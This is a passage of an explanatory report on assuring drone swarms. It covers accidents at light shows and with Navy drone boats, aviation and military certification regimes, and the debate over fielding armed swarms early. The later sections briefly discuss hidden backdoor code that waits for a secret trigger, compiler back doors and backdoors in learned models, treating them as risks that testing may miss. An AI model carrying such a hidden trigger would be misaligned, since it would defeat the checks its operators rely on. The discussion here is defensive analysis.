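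The geofence setting was also wrong. A geofence is a virtual boundary, and drones that cross it shut down their motors or take some other emergency action. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced the buffer at this boundary from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value, WDBO reports. Stray drones could therefore get closer to the crowd than the company now allowed.

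The company had no formal procedure for a second person to check such settings. The pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years, according to FOX 35 Orlando. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as one show in a hundred by the rule of three. The pilot told investigators that another five or ten minutes and another run through the checklist might have changed the outcome.

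At least 43 drones went out of control, but the pilot let the others finish, judging that pausing the show and recovering them in mid-air would be more dangerous. Those drones landed without further trouble. Sky Elements accepts the findings and says the crew did not follow company procedures that night. It now requires two certified pilots, an independent check of the settings, and larger safety zones. The crew can no longer change certain flight settings at the site.

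### Sydney and SeaTac

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones from a show of up to 1,000 fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour and onto its wharves. The operator, the British company Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency conditions after takeoff (Nelson, 2026, *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*). The company says this made the drones' positions less accurate, and that some drones responded with an emergency landing.

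If that is right, the software did what it was programmed to do, and landing is a defensible choice for a drone that can no longer determine its position well enough to fly home through a dense formation. But a witness said some drones came down on a concrete marina within metres of people. The festival's organisers said that, as far as they knew, no drone had landed outside the exclusion zone, and Skymagic said none had left the show's safety boundary. The witness's account and these statements could both be true if people were standing close to the edge of the zone.

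The company had tested the drones, rehearsed the show and carried out preflight checks, according to Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*. None of these could have revealed a change that began after takeoff. The pilots stopped the whole fleet in the air, assessed the situation and then sent the unaffected drones home, which suggests the control link to those drones still worked.

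Skymagic said that early indications showed no foul play but that it was still investigating every possibility. *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) reports that the organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks. The ATSB said it was gathering information, and *Diváci show v Sydney nevěřili svým očím*, on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the agency opened an investigation. An operator's statement in the days after an accident is weaker evidence than the finished investigations in Melbourne and Orlando. The emphasis in the Orlando investigation shifted from an unsent file in the preliminary report to a misplaced centre in the final one.

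A similar failure occurred at a Fourth of July show in SeaTac, Washington, where 55 of 200 drones fell. FLYING Magazine's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* quotes the operator, Mathew Quinn of Great Lakes Drone Co., as saying that the drones should have returned to their launch point if they lost their signal. Instead, several made emergency landings because they lost satellite positioning. Every drone had been receiving signals from at least 28 satellites before takeoff. As in Sydney, this is the operator's account, but it fits how common autopilots work.

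### The US Navy's drone boats

The US Navy's 2025 trials are closer to swarms, because the Navy wants boats that can move in groups without a person commanding each one. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two failures off California. In July, a drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Two competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, each made one of the boats.

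Some weeks earlier, a crewed support boat had been towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical treatment.

An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a mix of software failures and human error caused both incidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This is plausible, since researchers who searched verified computer systems for errors found most of them where the verified parts met other software. Videos confirm the collision, but the explanation rests on one person's account, without the kind of recordings and flight data available for the light shows.

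The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused an almost $20 million contract with the company. The pause followed the more recent incident but does not prove that L3Harris's software was at fault.

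Finding faults is one purpose of a trial, so these failures aren't simply evidence against testing or the boats, and it is better for a boat to stall off California than in a war. But the towing accident also shows that testers can't always assume a robot is inactive. Engineers usually plan tests around what the software should do during a mission, but this boat accelerated while under tow. A certifier would want evidence that the engine stays off during towing, whichever program sends the command.

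Neither incident reveals much about emergent behaviour. One involved a single drone boat and a crewed vessel. The other involved two drone boats, and nothing in the public account indicates that they were coordinating when they collided.

### One cause, many drones

Far too many drones were lost at the light shows for the breakdowns to be unrelated. If each drone in a fleet of 500 had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of falling during a show, the chance of losing ten or more would be about 1 in 6 billion, yet the Melbourne show lost 427. These were common-cause failures, in which the same wind, wrong settings or radio conditions affected many drones at once.

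In Melbourne, drones that fell from the upper layers also hit others, causing further losses. But each drone was trying to follow its own path, without responding to the others. The light shows therefore can't reveal whether a set of local rules produces the right group behaviour, or how a real swarm would have coped.

A real swarm in Melbourne would have had the same motor trouble. Drones that could detect one another might have avoided some of the collisions, but they might also have spread the disturbance, because a drone pushed sideways by the wind can make its neighbours move too. A disturbance spread this way in simulations by Yao and colleagues, where one drone with a false position caused another to crash. Nobody can determine from the light shows which effect would have been stronger.

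The shared causes also weakened the exclusion zone that was supposed to limit the damage, because the wind that made drones fall carried them farther. Operators calculate this zone from the height of the drones, their top speed and the wind limit. In Melbourne, the rules required 70 metres at a height of 122 metres, but the crew's zone was only 47 to 54 metres. Even 70 metres would not have been enough, since the ATSB calculated that drones at the planned height, with a tailwind of twice the limit, would need a zone of more than 100 metres.

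In Orlando, the wrong heading moved both the show and its geofence towards the audience. Multiplying the chance of losing control by the chance of a failed boundary would have greatly underestimated the risk, because both depended on the same settings. A boundary device with its own position data, set up by a different person, would have been less likely to have the same error.

Calculating a failure rate from accidents also requires the number of shows that went well. No total is available here, though one pilot's 300 shows suggest that it is large. The well-documented accidents are those that happened in front of crowds or attracted official investigators. A company that loses ten drones over an empty field during a rehearsal has little reason to announce it, so the public record probably omits many of the smaller failures that would be most useful for estimating how often a larger one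 might occur.

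## What regulators and armed forces accept as evidence

The operators of the Melbourne and Orlando drone shows did not have to produce the software evidence that regulators require for an airliner. Aviation authorities rarely apply their demanding software scheme to small drones, and applying it would still leave part of the swarm problem unsolved.

### How aviation software earns approval

The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, accept it as one way to show that software is fit for a certified aircraft. Engineers first assess the worst effect a software failure could have, which determines how many of the standard's objectives they must meet.

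| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | None |

Most of the objectives concern verification through reviews, analysis and tests, which relies on tracing. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into finer requirements for each program, then write code and tests for each finer requirement. An inspector must be able to follow any requirement down to its code and tests, and any piece of code back up to the requirement that justifies it.

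At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a robot turns back if it has fewer than five neighbours and detects no obstacle. Three tests are enough: four neighbours and no obstacle (it turns back), five neighbours and no obstacle (it doesn't), and four neighbours with an obstacle (it doesn't). The first and second tests differ only in the number of neighbours, and the first and third only in whether there is an obstacle.

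The standard bases Level A on disciplined development rather than a measured failure rate, because nobody can measure rates as low as one failure in a billion hours.

### A requirement that belongs to no single robot

The alpha algorithm could pass all of this and still fail. An engineer would write "the swarm stays connected" as the top requirement and "turn back with fewer than five neighbours" as the requirement for each robot. The code would match the second requirement and pass the three tests. But meeting the second requirement doesn't guarantee the first, because twelve robots could split into two groups of six in which each robot still has five neighbours.

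By design, DO-178C takes the software's requirements from a separate process, in which engineers argue that meeting the requirements for the parts will meet the requirement for the whole. They can usually do this for a wing flap, but nobody has a general method for doing it for emergent behaviour.

Some group requirements can be split into requirements on each drone. For example, the two-metre rule follows from a braking rule that each drone can obey on its own, given limits on speed, delay and position error, so the ordinary scheme suits it fairly well.

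The levels are also hard to assign to swarm software, because the scheme was developed for single aircraft but whoever sets the level has to consider the whole fleet. A small drone falling into an empty field might count as a minor failure, which would put its software at level D. If 500 drones share that software and fall together, the effect could be much worse.

### AERoS, stage by stage

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for assuring emergent behaviour, adapted from AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning. The process specifies safety for the swarm as a whole rather than for the individual robot, as Abeywickrama and colleagues explain in their later cloakroom study. The stages below follow the order of AMLAS, with the cloakroom as the example.

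1. Scoping: the team describes the swarm, its setting and the harm that its group behaviour could cause. The cloakroom is meant for events with 50 to 10,000 people, so blocked fire exits matter. The team has to judge which other hazards to include.
2. Requirements: the team turns each hazard into a measurable statement about the group, such as "fewer than 10 per cent of the robots stand still". Nothing in the process determines that 10 per cent is the right number.
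3. Data: the team collects evidence of how the swarm behaves, and chooses which conditions the data should represent.
4. Building the behaviour: in machine learning, this is where engineers train the model. For a swarm, designers choose and adjust the local rules, usually by trial and error.
5. Verification: the team checks the behaviour against the requirements, then decides how closely simulations and real robots must agree.
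6. Deployment: the team puts the swarm into its real setting and watches for signs that the earlier assumptions no longer hold. Somebody has to decide which signs justify stopping it.

The cloakroom study could miss some failures because of how it sampled and averaged its data. Its simple simulator recorded 50 steps a second, but the formal model used only one of every 50. The robots can travel at two metres per second, so one could cut across a corner of the forbidden zone and leave between two samples. The researchers also averaged the data over 1,000 trials, so one very bad trial would hardly show. A visit lasting less than a second probably doesn't matter for a fire exit, but the same sampling would be useless for detecting collisions.

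AERoS rightly focuses developers on what the swarm as a whole must do, but it can't supply the thresholds or the missing proofs. It is most useful for organising an argument that an assessor can challenge. No aviation authority seems to have adopted it.

### What civil authorities ask of multi-drone flights

Civil authorities mostly avoid assessing the software by limiting who a falling drone could hit. The table gives the main rules as of 2025.

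| Authority | Usual limits | What a multi-drone flight needs |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, United States | One drone per pilot, in sight, no higher than about 120 metres, with restrictions on flying over people | A waiver, if the FAA finds that the flight can be safe under stated conditions |
| EASA, European Union | For low-risk flights: in sight and no higher than 120 metres, with distances that depend on the drone | Normally an authorisation from a national authority, after a risk assessment |
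| CASA, Australia | One drone per pilot, in sight, no higher than 120 metres and at least 30 metres from other people | CASA's approval, with conditions for the operator |

Small drones under the FAA's ordinary rules don't need an airworthiness certificate, so nobody has to submit their software for the kind of examination DO-178C describes. The FAA's August 2025 proposal for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight relied largely on manufacturers declaring that their aircraft met accepted standards.

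The European risk assessment usually follows SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), a method from an international group of aviation authorities. EASA adopted version 2.5 in 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. Rate the risk to people on the ground, from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
2. Rate the risk of meeting other aircraft.
3. Combine the two ratings into an assurance level from I to VI.
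4. Provide the evidence for that level, and show that the drone will stay out of neighbouring areas.

The evidence required for the same drone software can change with the number of people below. A drone less than a metre across, flying no faster than 25 metres per second over a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, has a ground risk rating of 6. If the operator closes the area to the public, the rating falls to 1. In airspace reserved for the flight, a rating of 6 gives level V and a rating of 1 gives level I. At level V, the method requires a great deal of evidence that engineers designed the drone's systems for reliability, while at level I it requires none.

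This is a reasonable way to regulate a light show. A boundary can protect spectators from undiscovered faults, including malicious ones, as long as the drones can't cross it. But the accident investigations show that wind or a wrong setting can make the boundary and the flight plan fail together, so regulators should require much stronger evidence that the drones will stay inside the boundary than that they will fly the show correctly.

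SORA also suits one aircraft better than hundreds. Its target is no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. If 500 drones each just met that target, their operator could expect one death per 2,000 hours of shows. Version 2.0 also left collisions between unmanned aircraft for a later edition, although drones hitting each other is among the most obvious hazards in a swarm.

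Keeping people away from a swarm only works for some jobs. It isn't possible when the swarm has to search a city after an earthquake or fly a military mission where the enemy is.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on armed swarms is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select targets themselves and "semi-autonomous" ones that engage only targets an operator has selected. It doesn't apply to unarmed machines, so a reconnaissance swarm is exempt even if it runs the same coordination software as an armed swarm.

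For the weapons it covers, the Directive requires "rigorous" verification and realistic testing, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". It is right to include emergent behaviour, but it gives no method or pass mark, and testers can't write a test for behaviour that nobody has anticipated. It also leaves the definition of failure open. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but someone has to decide what is acceptable.

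Software changed after the first operational tests needs further testing. The Pentagon's test office can require tests of each new operating state, and changes to the "state transition matrix", which records how the system can move between states, may require retesting the whole system. That matrix has 100 entries for one robot with ten states, but would have 10⁴⁰ for twenty such robots considered together. Testers would have to summarize the swarm's states instead, and how they did so would determine which changes they noticed.

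Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before use. A swarm like Nemyx, whose operator marks the targets, would probably count as semi-autonomous and not need this review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing rules.

It is unclear how much the review has constrained anyone. No weapon had needed it by March 2019, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon still discloses little about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

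### A missing sentence on lost communications

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* explicitly required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications failed, the weapons would not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits that sentence.

The change may matter less than it seems. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would count as an autonomous weapon under the current definition, so it would normally need the senior review. The 2023 text also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator, and with the link down it can only stop. But a swarm that can finish within those limits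 may continue, and certifiers no longer have a single plain sentence to test it against.

The definitions are also hard to apply to a moving battle. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the swarm arrives. The Directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one as part of the original target. Until someone settles this, engineers can't specify exactly what the software should do in that situation, so testing can't show that the software handles it correctly.

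The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the Directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No revised text seems to be public, so the 2023 version is the best available guide.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would write the review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would also require fail-safes that allow manual control, records of how weapons select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The repository could be especially useful for swarms, because the small failures that would reveal a pattern rarely become public.

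### Who does the testing

The Pentagon has a detailed framework for this work, but the office responsible for the testing has shrunk. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to go with the Directive. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The Arms Control Association reports that the budget request in 2026 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would nevertheless make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies.

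A GAO survey in October 2026 suggests that military AI projects don't consistently follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, which include verification and monitoring in use. GAO asked officials on ten projects about the guidelines. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, some projects were at an early stage, and the findings aren't specific to swarms. They still make it risky to assume that a written requirement produces the evidence it calls for.

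The British Army is gathering evidence through flight trials. Its test bed has eight drones, and soldiers have completed eight weeks of experiments, according to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Two industry teams, led by BlueBear and Applied Intuition, supplied competing systems for the programme's first phase. More trials are due in 2026 and 2027.

Dstl calls the experiments successful but does not report how many flights, failures or lost links there were. Even if the soldiers made four swarm flights on each of forty days without a failure, and nobody changed the software, the failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent by the rule of three. The army describes the trials as a way to decide what to develop next, and such a record would be useful for that, but it would be weak evidence for certifying a larger swarm.

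### Malfunction and malicious code under each regime

The regimes differ even more on malicious code than on malfunction.

| Regime | Evidence about malfunction | Evidence about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Traced requirements, tests and code coverage, according to severity | No direct search, but developers must explain or remove code without a requirement |
| FAA waivers and CASA approvals | Mainly safe procedures and distance from people | Usually none about the drone's code |
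| SORA | Little at level I, much more at levels V and VI | Mostly outside the method's scope |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic testing, including analysis of emergent behaviour | Protection against tampering, and repeated cyber testing |
| Pentagon software instruction of 2026 | Code review and testing | Security review, and records of the AI models used |

DO-178C is meant to catch accidental errors, but it also offers some protection against hidden code. Ordinary tests will almost certainly never run code that waits for a secret number. At levels A to C, however, developers have to account for any code the tests didn't reach, and should then notice that no requirement explains it. At level A, they must also check compiled instructions that don't trace directly to the source code, which would help against a compiler that inserts a back door, like Thompson's. An insider can still justify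 hidden code by inventing an innocent requirement and a matching test. The method also can't find a back door in a learned model, because the back door needn't have any lines of code of its own. Aviation has separate security standards for deliberate attacks.

Directive 3000.09 formally covers more, because its definition of failure includes both coding errors and an enemy's infiltration of the supply chain. This makes developers responsible for both, but grouping them can hide the fact that they require different evidence. Realistic flights mainly provide evidence about coding errors. The required cyber tests can show that particular attacks fail, but not that a supplier's code is free of hidden malicious code.

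The Directive also requires tests showing that engineers can quickly reprogram AI-enabled weapons to correct unwanted behaviour. This is sensible for accidental faults, but the same ability gives an intruder a fast way to insert malicious code unless the operator protects the update channel as carefully as the weapon.

The Pentagon's newer software instruction took effect on 8 September 2026. It treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Projects must also record which models wrote or tested the software. This record would help investigators trace a bad component later, but it doesn't show that any component is safe. The instruction also tells developers to reuse existing and open-source software before writing their own. Shared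 code gets more scrutiny, but a compromised library can affect more weapons.

### The case for fielding early

Supporters of early fielding argue that giving soldiers an unfinished swarm reveals more than testing a finished one in a laboratory. Albon reports that officials at the Alaskan jamming trial wanted to see whether companies could fix a failed system and bring back a better one the next day. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, wants engineers to work beside soldiers and test constantly in the field.

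Flying more drones can reveal accidental faults sooner. If such a fault appears in one flight in a thousand, ten drones each making ten flights a day would need a month to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, while three hundred drones flying at the same rate would need a day.

Delay can also harm soldiers, who may face an enemy with a working drone when they have none. The enemy's jamming may also have changed by the time a long test programme ends. Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than imperfect AI, KJZZ reports. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September 2026, is meant to develop a buying process built on rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

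A memo that Hegseth signed two days earlier shows how this could affect evidence, although it covers defences against drones rather than swarms. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials may give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The armed services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If the Pentagon applied that last rule to swarms, it would have to decide whether going from eight drones to eighty is a material change. The larger group may behave in ways that eight drones could not, even if the code is identical.

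### The case against

Learning from failures works best when each failure is small, visible and repairable. Robots in a swarm that share software can all fail at once, so an operator may lose the whole fleet in the first failure. If the swarm is armed, that failure may also kill someone.

The argument for early fielding is weakest for malicious code, which can stay inactive through years of training flights while confidence in the software grows. In discussing the 90-day deadline for the new Directive, Senator Gallego (2026) raised a related worry that adversaries could manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause incidents, in the hope that a host country would restrict US forces.

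Much of the dispute comes from confusing field testing with deployment. Emeneker argues for more trials in realistic conditions, which critics of haste should also welcome. It doesn't follow that a swarm should carry weapons near civilians before those trials are over. An army could first release each version to a few unarmed drones, record every failure, and expand only after a set number of flights. This would catch many accidental faults, with tolerable drawbacks. It would do little to catch malicious code that waits for a trigger, so the army has to search for such code before release, however urgent the need.
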